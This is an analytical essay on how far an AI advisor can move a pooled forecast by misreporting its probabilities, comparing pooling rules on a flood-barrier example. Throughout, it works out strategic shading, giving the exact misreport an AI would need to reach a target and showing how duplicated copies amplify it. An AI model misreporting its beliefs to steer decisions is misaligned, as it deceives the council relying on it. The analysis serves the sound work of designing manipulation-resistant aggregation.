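# How far an AI advisor can steer a pooled forecast by misreporting its beliefs

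## Pooled forecasts, AI advisors and misreported beliefs

A pooled forecast is a single probability computed from the probabilities that several experts give for the same event. Groups pool forecasts because the combined probability is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. The standard explanation, given by the public forecasting website Metaculus, is that forecasters have separate information and biases, and the biases tend to cancel unless the whole group leans the same way. The political scientist Philip Tetlock showed that pooled forecasts could beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified material.

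AI systems now forecast well enough to join groups that pool their forecasts. An AI advisor, meaning an AI system whose reported probability is one input to the pooled forecast, raises an old problem of human committees. An expert who wants the pooled forecast to land near a particular figure may move it closer by reporting a probability they don't believe. How far the expert can move it depends a good deal on the formula used to combine the reports.

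### Four pooling rules and a panel of nine

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to pay for a flood barrier, and asks nine experts how likely the river is to overtop the existing wall in the next ten years. Eight are human and report 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The ninth is an AI advisor that believes the probability is 0.40 and, for now, reports 0.40.

The council needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns the nine reports into one number. The mean adds up the reports and divides by nine, and a linear pool also allows unequal weights. The median is the middle report when they are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. A trimmed mean drops the same number of reports from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. The logarithmic pool converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages those, and converts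 the average back to a probability. In log-odds, 0.50 becomes 0, 0.20 becomes −1.39 and 0.01 becomes −4.60, so reports very close to zero or one shift the result much more than they do in an ordinary mean.

| Pooling rule | Eight humans alone | With the AI's honest 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.344 | 0.350 |
| Median | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Mean without the top and bottom report | 0.342 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.337 | 0.344 |

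When everyone reports honestly, the choice of pooling rule hardly affects the forecast. Adding the AI changes the forecast a little, most of all under the median rule. The middle two of the eight human reports are 0.30 and 0.35, so a ninth report on the high side moves the median to 0.35. An advisor can therefore move the pooled forecast without misreporting anything, which is what the council wants it to do. The rules give very different forecasts only when somebody submits an extreme number.

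Metaculus's headline figure, the community prediction, is the median of its users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more. The site describes it as "fairly insensitive to outliers". In an example from its documentation, one forecaster gives 80% and another 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. When a third forecaster gives 20%, it falls to 60%, whereas a mean would fall to 53%. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor the later ones.

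Until November 2024, Metaculus also ran the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight and recalibrate each user's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.107, only slightly better than the community prediction's 0.108.

Other pooling rules are also in use. LIBOR, for decades the benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed mean of banks' submissions. A language model gives different answers to the same question from one run to the next, so builders of AI forecasters often take the plain mean of several runs. A single AI report to a panel is therefore often already a small pool. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found the mean of many runs very hard to beat. They also tried having a language model weigh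 all the forecasts and produce a final number. That did substantially worse than the mean because the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions, a serious flaw when pooling reports from experts who might exaggerate. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, most of the winning bots in its contests for automated forecasters also combine several forecasts of their own, then recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

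### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about level with the best humans. Metaculus runs the strictest comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

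Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. Most bots are much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Adding members to a crowd doesn't improve it if the new members are much worse.

Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that both people and AI systems enter. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI came third, though he adds that luck plays a heavy part in any such contest. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counted the Cup among the tests on which AI forecasters equal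 or beat top humans. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such standings to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-heads. He is a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, so this caution goes against his own interest.

A third line of evidence is more contested. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its operators announced probable parity in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters could see the market price. An analysis titled *The copier line* counts 527 forecasters on the benchmark, of whom 442 scored worse than the price they were shown and none demonstrably beat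 it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likewise argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. Good Judgment earns its money from human superforecasters, but the objection is a good one. It matters for pooling because an AI that copies the market may be very accurate and still add nothing to a panel whose members have all looked at the market.

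It is also unclear how far these results apply to the questions a council would ask. Alexander limits the claim of parity to traditional questions and says it is still open whether AI can handle conditional ones, which concern how one event would change the chances of another. An example is how much a barrier would reduce the damage.

### Mixed crowds of humans and AI

Few public forecasts yet combine human and AI predictions into one number. Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, though it can include them. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by political scientists at Bright Line Watch, a project that monitors American democracy, lists expert medians, the Metaculus community's figures and the forecasts of three AI companies side by side without combining them. But top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis,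 as de Neufville notes, so the eight "human" reports on a real panel would probably include some AI input.

The evidence is mixed on whether combining AI and human forecasts helps. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market, where the price is a sort of pooled human forecast. The AI alone did slightly worse than the price, but combining the two did better than the price alone, so the AI's forecasts must have contained information that the price didn't reflect.

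Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, got the opposite result. They had AI models and people rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, by expected success, and later compared the rankings with the outcomes. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and the best human's had 0.45. Combining those two gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combining the best model with another strong one gave 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant. Every larger ensemble they tried did worse than the best single model, and they warn of an "augmentation trap" in which human judgment, added as a last filter, reintroduces noise.

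These findings are fairly consistent. Averaging helps when panel members are similarly skilled and make different mistakes, and hurts when one is far more skilled than the rest. (The Kickstarter study also pooled rankings rather than probabilities, with three human experts and a small set of projects.) Since the top AI systems and the top humans now perform about equally well on ordinary forecasting questions, a mixed panel makes sense, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for one. The case for such a panel rests on the assumption that all its members report what they believe.

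### Belief, report and target

An expert's belief, report and target can differ. The belief is the probability the expert would give if nothing depended on the answer, the report is the probability it submits, and the target is the value it wants the pooled forecast to take. Strategic shading means reporting a probability different from one's belief in order to move the pooled forecast.

Many bad reports involve no shading. If the AI advisor misreads a river gauge and therefore believes and reports 0.70, it has made an honest error. If the events to which it gives 0.70 happen only half the time, it is poorly calibrated, and if its probabilities are generally too close to zero or one, it is overconfident. In all these cases the advisor reports what it believes, and the error is in the belief. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists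 calibration problems among the recurring weaknesses of language-model forecasters.

An expert can also misreport for reasons unrelated to the pool. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive payment equal to the probability the forecaster put on the actual outcome. An advisor that believes 0.40 and reports *p* then expects 0.4*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 − 0.2*p*, and does best by reporting zero. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because its expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, the same advisor expects a penalty of 0.4(1 − *p*)² + 0.6*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.40. But a proper scoring rule only makes honesty the best way to earn the score, and an advisor that also cares about the flood barrier has to weigh that concern against its score.

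A language model's beliefs are harder to distinguish from its reports than a person's are. Alur and colleagues found that their models hedge, so an event with a true probability of around 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. The researchers think this probably comes from the stage of training that uses human ratings to shape a model's answers. The hedging isn't strategic, and a fixed curve that pushes every forecast away from 0.5 corrects much of the distortion.

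Suppose instead that a developer trains an AI on ratings from people who like answers that sound sure, and the AI learns to report 0.25 where its evidence supports 0.40. This is probably not shading under the definition above. The AI would also give 0.25 on a quiz question with nothing depending on the answer, so 0.25 counts as its belief, and the fault is overconfidence. Training may well have selected for influence, if the raters liked confident answers because those answers persuaded them, but a more useful test is whether the number changes with the setting. If the AI gives 0.40 when its answer won't be used and 0.25 when it has learned that the answer will enter an average, it is responding to the pool, and the council should treat the report as shading whether or not the AI has anything that deserves to be called a motive.

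An AI's answers vary between runs, so for that test its belief has to mean something like its average answer over many runs with nothing at stake. One odd answer proves little. The AI's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its belief either because, as Xu and colleagues point out, AI agents can reach conclusions that their own preceding steps don't support.

### Belief-driven and stake-driven advisors

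In the council example, the honest pooled forecast is 0.35 and the AI believes 0.40. A belief-driven advisor tries to move the pooled forecast to its own belief, 0.40. It thinks the other experts have underestimated the risk from the river, and it wants the decision to rest on the right number. It has no interest in the barrier itself. If the council pools forecasts by taking the mean, the advisor has to report 0.85 to bring the result to 0.40.

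If the AI is by far the best forecaster in the group, as the best model was in the Kickstarter study, pulling the pooled forecast towards its belief makes the forecast more accurate. But the council set up a panel because it didn't know whom to trust, and an advisor that exaggerates until the pooled forecast matches its own belief has in effect replaced the panel. The pooled forecast also loses whatever the hydrologists knew that the advisor didn't. An advisor that took their information into account would move its belief towards theirs after seeing their reports. A belief-driven advisor is one that still believes 0.40 after allowing for what the others are likely to think.

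A stake-driven advisor gains from a higher or lower pooled forecast, so its target differs from its belief. Suppose the firm that hopes to build the barrier supplied the AI and tuned it to favour the firm's business. The AI's belief is still 0.40, but its target might be 0.60, or as high as possible. An AI working for a developer with land behind the barrier might have a target of 0.10. Instructions or training that favour a client are enough to create such a stake, even if the AI itself receives no money. Researchers have begun to test whether language models slant their advice under these conditions.

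The two advisors react differently to the rest of the panel. If the humans' reports already put the pool at 0.40, the belief-driven advisor has nothing to gain by misreporting and reports honestly, while the construction firm's AI still tries to move the pool. But on a single question where the pool is low, both may submit 0.85, and the council can't tell from that number which advisor it has hired.

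## How far one report can move each pooling rule

The eight human reports on the flood panel stay fixed at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, while the AI's report varies from 0 to 1. The range of pooled forecasts the AI can reach depends on the pooling rule. Why the AI might prefer one forecast to another doesn't matter yet. The figures assume that the humans don't react to the AI's report; if they did, its influence could be greater.

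### The mean

The eight human reports add up to 2.75, so if the AI reports *r*, the mean is (2.75 + *r*)/9. An honest report of 0.40 gives a pooled forecast of 0.350. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.417, and reporting 0 lowers it to 0.306.

The same calculation works for any linear pool. Let *w* be the AI's weight, *b* its belief and *H* the weighted average of the human reports. The pooled forecast is *wr* + (1 − *w*)*H*, and with an honest report it would have been *wb* + (1 − *w*)*H*. Subtracting one from the other removes the humans altogether:

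shift = *w*(*r* − *b*)

The AI can work out exactly how far a given misreport will move the mean without knowing what anyone else submitted. The range of means it can reach is always *w* wide (here 1/9, or about 0.11), whether or not the humans agree. An AI that believes the probability is 0.40 can raise the forecast by up to 0.067 but lower it by only 0.044, because it has more room to misreport above 0.40 than below it.

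Many groups don't weight their experts equally. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes an expert's weight as representing how much the aggregator trusts that expert. If the AI has done well on the council's earlier questions and now counts three times as much as each human, its share of the total weight rises from 1/9 to 3/11. The honest forecast hardly changes, at 0.359, but the reachable range now runs from 0.250 to 0.523.

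A council has good reason to weight its experts unequally, because doing so can make the pooled forecast more accurate. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 1,121 pairs of language models from ForecastBench and measured how often a pair could match or beat a stronger single model that wasn't in it. The share of pairs that did so was 6% with a plain average and 28% with weights fitted to past questions. But an expert with a larger weight can also move the forecast further, and an AI that earns its weight on routine questions keeps it for the flood barrier, where it may have much more reason to misreport.

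### The median

The median of nine reports is the fifth lowest. The fourth- and fifth-lowest human reports are 0.30 and 0.35. If the AI reports anything above 0.35, the median is 0.35, and if it reports anything below 0.30, the median is 0.30. If it reports a number between those two, that number is the median. The AI can therefore move the pooled forecast only within the range from 0.30 to 0.35.

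If the AI honestly reports 0.40, the median is 0.35. This is the highest median its report can produce, so reporting 0.60 or 1 instead changes nothing. The AI can still lower the forecast by up to 0.05, slightly more than it could under the mean.

The median gives less protection the further apart the two middle humans are, so it is weakest on split panels, where a council most needs help deciding. Suppose the hydrologists disagree about whether an upstream dam will hold, and report 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90. If the AI honestly reports 0.40, the council's forecast is 0.40, but by misreporting the AI could move it anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. Under the mean, the AI could only move the forecast between 0.444 and 0.556. On a nine-member panel with equal weights, the median gives the AI a narrower range than the mean when the two middle humans are less than 1/9 apart, and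 a wider range when they are more than 1/9 apart.

The AI can move the median somewhat less when the number of humans is odd. With seven humans and one AI, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth reports in order. One of those is always the middle human's report, so the AI can influence only the other, which has half the weight.

Giving the AI more weight also lets it move the median further. If it counts as three experts, the range on the original panel grows from 0.30–0.35 to 0.30–0.40. Metaculus weights its median by recency and lets users reaffirm an unchanged forecast, which presumably counts as a fresh one. An automated forecaster could reaffirm every hour with almost no effort, so a site with this kind of rule would have reason for caution if it included bots in its main figure.

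### The trimmed mean

An AI that reports 1 still affects the result under a rule that drops the highest and lowest reports. The rule drops the AI's report, but that report changes which other reports the rule drops.

When the AI honestly reports 0.40, the rule drops the lowest and highest reports, which are the human 0.20 and the human 0.50, and the other seven average 0.350. If the AI reports 1 instead, the rule drops the AI's report and keeps the human 0.50, so the average rises to 0.364. Any AI report above 0.50 counts as 0.50, and any report below 0.20 counts as 0.20, which gives an average of 0.321.

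LIBOR used this kind of rule, and it explains why a trader could want a bank's quote discarded.

The reachable range is the distance between the highest and lowest human reports, divided by the number of reports the rule keeps. On the flood panel it is 0.30/7, or 0.043, less than half the mean's range. On the split panel it is 0.80/7, or 0.114, slightly wider than the mean's 0.111. A single human with an extreme opinion is enough to widen the range.

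Dropping more reports doesn't reliably limit the AI's influence. On the original panel, dropping two from each end lets the AI move the pooled forecast between 0.320 and 0.360, and dropping three lets it move the forecast between 0.317 and 0.350. Dropping four leaves only the median, and the range widens to 0.300 to 0.350. As more reports are dropped, the AI's report affects fewer of the remaining numbers, but each of them counts for more in the average.

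### The logarithmic pool

For moderate reports, the logarithmic pool gives a forecast close to the mean. If the AI reports 0.90, the mean is 0.406 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.412. The two rules diverge when the report is close to 0 or 1.

| AI's report | Mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | 0.350 | 0.344 |
| 0.90 | 0.406 | 0.412 |
| 0.99 | 0.416 | 0.478 |
| 0.999 | 0.417 | 0.542 |
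| 0.9999 | 0.417 | 0.604 |
| 0.999999 | 0.417 | 0.718 |

If the AI raises its report from 0.99 to 0.999, its odds rise about tenfold, from 99:1 to 999:1. When the pool averages log-odds over nine experts, this multiplies the pooled odds by the ninth root of ten, about 1.29. Each further 9 in the AI's report multiplies the pooled odds by about the same factor, so the AI can push the pooled forecast arbitrarily close to 1, or arbitrarily close to 0 by reporting a small enough probability. The shift formula from the linear pool still holds, but in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

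The effect is larger with fewer experts. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), two equally weighted experts report 0.001 and 0.5, and the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03. The mean would give 0.25.

A report of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so it fixes the pooled result whatever the others think. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this 0/1 forcing and note that the pool deadlocks if one source reports 0 and another reports 1. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a veto and treats it as an advantage when each member of a group needs a guarantee against outcomes they detest. Giving each of a council's nine members a veto is of little use when the council wants a forecast.

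Software conventions can cause the same problem in other rules. For every rule they test, Peng and colleagues set the pooled forecast to 1 whenever at least one forecast is 1 and none is 0. This does no harm in their study, but on the flood panel it would let the AI move even the median to 1 by reporting exactly 1 instead of 0.9999.

One reason to use a logarithmic pool is that extreme reports from honest experts often contain a lot of information. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example with two experts and an event that is as likely as not. One expert has learned the outcome and reports 0 or 1, while the other knows nothing and reports 0.5. The mean gives 0.25 or 0.75 and wastes what the first expert knows. An honest expert who has reasoned correctly and reports certainty is right, so the aggregator should adopt that report. Logarithmic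 pooling also predicted best in Allard and colleagues' geological simulations, and linear pooling predicted worst.

These arguments depend on honest reports. Arieli and colleagues assume non-strategic experts, and a report of 0.9999 looks the same whether the AI has seen a crack in the wall or made the number up. Even when experts are honest, an extreme forecast is a poor sign that the expert knows more. In the same paper, a rule that always follows whichever of two experts is further from 0.5 has a worse worst case than the plain average.

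### Clipping

The usual fix is clipping, which replaces any report outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of the interval. Allard and colleagues suggest limits such as 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid deadlocks. On the flood panel, those limits narrow the AI's range from everything between 0 and 1 to 0.203–0.542, which is still three times as wide as its range under the mean. Limits of 0.01 and 0.99 narrow it to 0.248–0.478.

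A council has to clip the individual reports before pooling them. Clipping only the final forecast to 0.01–0.99 would have no effect here, because the AI's report of 0.9999 moves the pooled forecast to 0.604, which is already within those limits.

Tighter limits also discard real knowledge. The chance that a dam will fail this year might be one in ten thousand, but limits of 0.01 and 0.99 would record every expert who knew this as saying one in a hundred. For the flood wall, where all the human forecasts are between 0.20 and 0.50, tight limits discard very little. I expect the right limits to depend on how rare the event is, and one setting for all questions will be wrong for some of them.

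### Extremizing

Forecasters often extremize a pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 0.5, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than one. One reason, given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1, so random errors near the ends tend to push an average towards the middle. The other, as Peng and colleagues summarize it, is that experts hold partly independent information. If each of eight hydrologists has seen a different piece of evidence that the wall will hold, someone who had seen all eight pieces would be more confident than any one of the hydrologists.

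The extremizing factor multiplies every expert's influence on the log-odds scale, including the AI's. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) derives a factor that approaches √3, about 1.73, as the panel grows. The result concerns averages of numerical estimates pushed away from a known starting point, so using it on log-odds is a stretch, but 1.73 is reasonable for illustration. With honest reports, this factor lowers the flood panel's pooled forecast from 0.344 to 0.246. If the AI reports 0.999, the factor raises the pooled forecast from 0.542 to 0.572. The AI's misreport therefore moves the forecast by 0.33, compared with 0.20 without extremizing.

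Factors fitted to data can be larger. The LessWrong post *aggregating forecasts* describes a study in which the factor that gave the best Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921. With a factor of 3.921, a report of 0.999 would raise the flood forecast from 0.074 to 0.658.

Some pooling rules extremize under another name. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) multiply each of two experts' log-odds by an "influence weight" of 0.585 and add the results. The weights sum to 1.17, which is more than 1, so the rule extremizes. In one of their examples, a doctor combines an AI's risk score with a specialist's judgement. If the specialist says 0.30, an AI score of 0.40 gives a pooled forecast of 0.32, and an AI score of 0.99 gives 0.90. Chen and colleagues chose 0.585 to limit the damage in the worst case, but they considered only honest experts whose evidence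 is independent given the true level of risk, so their worst case doesn't include false reports.

The effects of extra weight and extremizing also compound. The retired Metaculus Prediction used both, according to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the flood panel, an AI with triple weight in a logarithmic pool extremized by a factor of 1.73 could move the forecast from 0.261 to 0.918 by reporting 0.999.

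### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an average's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point. In Donoho and Huber's finite-sample version, this is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the result beyond any bound. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives 1/*n* for the mean of *n* numbers, since one bad number is enough, and (*k* + 1)/*n* for a trimmed mean that drops *k* numbers from each end. For nine reports, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean, 2/9 for the mean without the highest and lowest reports, and 5/9 for the median, which is the trimmed mean with *k* = 4.

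Other authors count the largest share of misreports that a rule can tolerate. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this convention and gives zero for the mean, and its formula gives 4/9 for the median of nine reports. The two conventions converge in large samples, and textbooks quote 0% for the mean and 50% for the median.

These figures don't carry over neatly to probabilities, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, and one AI can't push the mean past 0.417. For a quantity with limits, *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) defines breakdown as the point where corrupted data drive the result to the limit. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) notes that statisticians disagree about whether reaching the limit should count.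 Taken literally, this definition reverses the usual ranking. The mean reaches 1 only if all nine experts report 1, while the trimmed mean needs eight of them, the median five and the logarithmic pool one.

I don't think this makes the mean the safest rule, because a distorted forecast would harm the council long before it reached 1. The same 2024 paper also uses a more practical definition, which measures how much corruption it takes to push the error past a chosen tolerance. If the council can tolerate an error of 0.06, one AI can break the mean by raising it 0.067. One AI can't break the median or the trimmed mean on the original panel, but on the split panel it can move the median from an honest 0.40 to 0.80.

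The median can fail this way despite its high breakdown point, which guarantees only that four false reports out of nine can't move the median outside the range of the five honest ones. That guarantee is weak when the honest experts range from 0.10 to 0.90.

### Several copies of one AI

So far the AI has supplied only one forecast in the pool. But it could supply several if a council bought forecasts from three firms without knowing that all three use the same underlying model, or if one firm entered its system under several names. Different models can also behave like copies, and Peng and colleagues cite evidence that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated.

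Copies of a report add to its influence on the pooled forecast but add no information. Allard and colleagues give the example of sources that all rest on the same piece of evidence, where the correct probability given all of them equals the probability given one. A pooling rule that uses only the reported probabilities can't distinguish these sources from independent ones that agree.

The table below shows what happens when every copy reports 1 alongside the same eight humans. The council clips reports to 0.01–0.99 for the logarithmic pool.

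| Copies of the AI | Mean | Median | Mean without top and bottom report | Logarithmic pool, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.425 | 0.555 | 0.747 |
| 8 | 0.672 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.877 |
| 9 | 0.691 | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.892 |

Under the mean, *m* copies of the AI have a combined weight of *m*/(8 + *m*), and the forecast moves in proportion to that weight. Three copies have the same effect as one AI with triple weight.

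Each added AI copy moves the median half a place up the ranked human reports. With seven copies it reaches 0.50, the highest human report and the limit while humans are in the majority. With eight copies and eight humans, the median is 0.75, the midpoint between 0.50 and the AI's report of 1. With nine copies, it is 1 whatever the humans report. A few copies therefore move the median much less than the mean, but a majority moves it much more.

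The trimmed mean loses most of its advantage once there is a second copy of the advisor, because the rule drops one copy's report and keeps the other's. With eight copies it does slightly worse than the mean, because it still drops the lowest human report. A council that trimmed a fixed share of the reports, instead of one from each end, would do better as the panel grew.

If the council knows which reports come from the same model, it can average them first and count the average as one report. Under every rule, this limits the AI's influence to what the one-copy row shows. Builders of AI forecasters already combine repeated runs of one model this way. It is hard to tell which reports belong together when the vendors don't disclose it.

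### The rules compared

The next table shows the range of pooled forecasts the AI can reach under each rule, for the original flood panel and the split one. The last column shows how many copies of the AI it takes to push the original panel's forecast above 0.50, the highest human report. In the weighted row, each copy has three times a human's weight.

| Pooling rule | Honest forecast | Reachable range | Reachable range, split panel | Copies needed to pass 0.50 |
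|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.350 | 0.306–0.417 | 0.444–0.556 | 3 |
| Linear pool, AI weighted three times | 0.359 | 0.250–0.523 | 0.364–0.636 | 1 |
| Median | 0.350 | 0.300–0.350 | 0.200–0.800 | 8 |
| Mean without top and bottom report | 0.350 | 0.321–0.364 | 0.443–0.557 | 3 |
| Logarithmic pool, no clipping | 0.344 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.001–0.999 | 0.344 | 0.203–0.542 | 0.317–0.683 | 1 |
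| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.01–0.99 | 0.344 | 0.248–0.478 | 0.375–0.625 | 2 |
| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.001–0.999 and extremized by 1.73 | 0.246 | 0.086–0.572 | 0.209–0.791 | 1 |

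## How much a strategic advisor exaggerates under averaging

The AI can move the flood panel's mean anywhere between 0.306 and 0.417. Its best report depends on its target and on what the other experts submit.

Suppose *n* experts have equal weights, the AI's target is *T*, and the other reports add up to *S*. If the AI reports *r*, the mean is (*S* + *r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *r* gives

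*r* = *nT* − *S*

When the formula gives a number above 1, the AI's best report is 1, and when it gives a number below 0, the best report is 0. The mean then misses the target, but no other report the AI could submit would bring it closer.

On the flood panel, *S* is 2.75, so a belief-driven AI with a target of 0.40 reports 9 × 0.40 − 2.75 = 0.85. For the construction firm's AI, with a target of 0.60, the formula gives 2.65, so it reports the maximum of 1. For the landowner's AI, with a target of 0.10, the formula gives −1.85, so it reports the minimum of 0.

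If *H* is the average of the other reports, the same formula becomes *r* = *H* + *n*(*T* − *H*). The AI multiplies the gap between its target and the human average, here only 0.056, by the number of experts and adds the result to the human average. A small disagreement therefore produces an extreme report, and more so on a larger panel. With the same human average and twelve experts instead of nine, the belief-driven AI would have to report 1.

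Renault and Trannoy (2011) give the best response for any set of weights in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, a study of votes whose result is the average. The advisor subtracts the others' weighted reports from its target and divides the remainder by its own weight. If the AI counts three times as much as each human, it only has to report 0.55 to bring the flood forecast to 0.40. A more heavily weighted advisor can reach its target with a much smaller misreport, and 0.55 would hardly stand out on a panel where one human reports 0.50.

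### What the advisor has to know

To hit its target exactly, the AI needs to know how many experts are on the panel and what their reports add up to, but not who reported what. An AI that aims to make the forecast as high as possible needs neither number, because its best report is 1 whatever the others report.

A small error in the belief-driven AI's estimate of the humans' average can change its report a lot. The AI reports 1 if it expects them to average 0.325 or less, and 0 if it expects 0.45 or more. Between those two figures, each error of 0.01 changes its report by 0.08. An AI that reports last and can see the other numbers avoids this problem, but if the council collects sealed reports, the AI has to guess the humans' average.

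An AI that is unsure what the humans will report may still exaggerate. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to average 0.294 or 0.394, and it wants to minimize the expected squared distance between the pooled mean and its target of 0.40. It then puts the midpoint into the formula and reports 0.85 as before. The mean ends up at 0.356 or 0.444, a miss of 0.044 either way. An honest report of 0.40 would give 0.306 or 0.394, a miss of 0.094 or 0.006. Exaggerating still gives the smaller expected squared distance.

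An AI advisor has no incentive to exaggerate if it doesn't know which way the hydrologists lean. If its best guess is that their forecasts average 0.40, the same as its own belief, it sees no gap to offset and reports 0.40. But an advisor that has read the hydrologists' earlier publications will usually have some idea which way they lean.

### When two experts both exaggerate

So far we have held the humans' reports fixed. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) examines what happens when everyone misreports. In its opening example, two people divide a unit of shared wealth between two assets, one that pays out only in the first of two possible states of the world and one that pays out only in the second. The share they put in the first asset is the mean of their reported probabilities for the first state. With logarithmic utility, each person's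 preferred share equals their own probability for that state, so both are belief-driven, meaning that each wants the pooled forecast to equal their own belief.

Each forecaster's best report is twice their own belief minus the other's report, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a hydrologist believes 0.30 and an AI believes 0.40. If both are honest, the mean is 0.35. The AI does better by reporting 0.50, the hydrologist responds with 0.10, and the AI moves to 0.70. The hydrologist's best report would now be −0.10, so they report 0. The AI then reports 0.80 and stops there, because the mean equals its own belief of 0.40 and the hydrologist can't go any lower. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster can do better by changing only their own report.

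The AI gets the forecast it wants here because its belief is closer to the middle of the scale, which gives it more room to exaggerate upwards than the hydrologist has to exaggerate downwards. If their beliefs lie on opposite sides of 0.5, say 0.10 and 0.60, they report 0 and 1, and the forecast is 0.50 instead of the 0.35 that honest reports would give. Chambers and colleagues cover all these cases with the rule that the forecast is the median of three numbers, the two beliefs and 1/2.

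### Phantom values

With more experts, the 1/2 becomes a whole row of numbers. For *n* people with equal weights and an event that either happens or doesn't, the equilibrium forecast is the median of the *n* beliefs together with 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. These added numbers are phantom values, fixed numbers that enter the median as if extra experts had submitted them. (The term comes from work on rules that nobody can game, where Hervé Moulin used the same device.)

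When everyone exaggerates, experts who want a higher forecast report 1 and those who want a lower one report 0. If *k* of the *n* experts report 1 and the rest report 0, the mean is *k*/*n*. These fractions are the phantom values. So the forecast either equals one of them or lies between two of them, at the belief of an expert who can move the mean to exactly that belief.

Rollmann gives a small example in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that shows both kinds of voter. Three members of a volleyball team are splitting 100 euros between balls and jerseys, and they want to spend 25, 40 and 65 on balls. In equilibrium, the first and third vote the extremes, 0 and 100, while the second votes 20, which brings the average to the 40 she wants. This is also the median of the three preferred amounts and the two phantom values, 33.3 and 66.7. Honest votes would have averaged 43.3, so exaggeration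 can lower the result.

If the humans on the flood panel believe what they originally reported and the AI believes 0.40, there are nine beliefs. Adding the eight phantom values, which run from 1/9 (0.111) to 8/9 (0.889), makes seventeen numbers. The forecast is the ninth in order, 0.40, compared with 0.35 if everyone reported honestly. To produce it, the five humans with beliefs below 0.40 report 0 and the two with beliefs above 0.40 report 1. The AI and the human who also believes 0.40 might each report 0.80. The council would see reports ranging from 0 to 1, although the group's beliefs all lie between 0.20 and 0.50.

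The belief-driven AI gets its 0.40 whether or not the humans shade, but this is partly a coincidence. The next table shows the forecast for all three versions of the AI.

| AI's target | Its best report to honest humans | Mean if the humans are honest | Mean if everyone is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (landowner) | 0 | 0.306 | 0.350 |
| 0.40 (its belief) | 0.85 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.60 (construction firm) | 1 | 0.417 | 0.400 |

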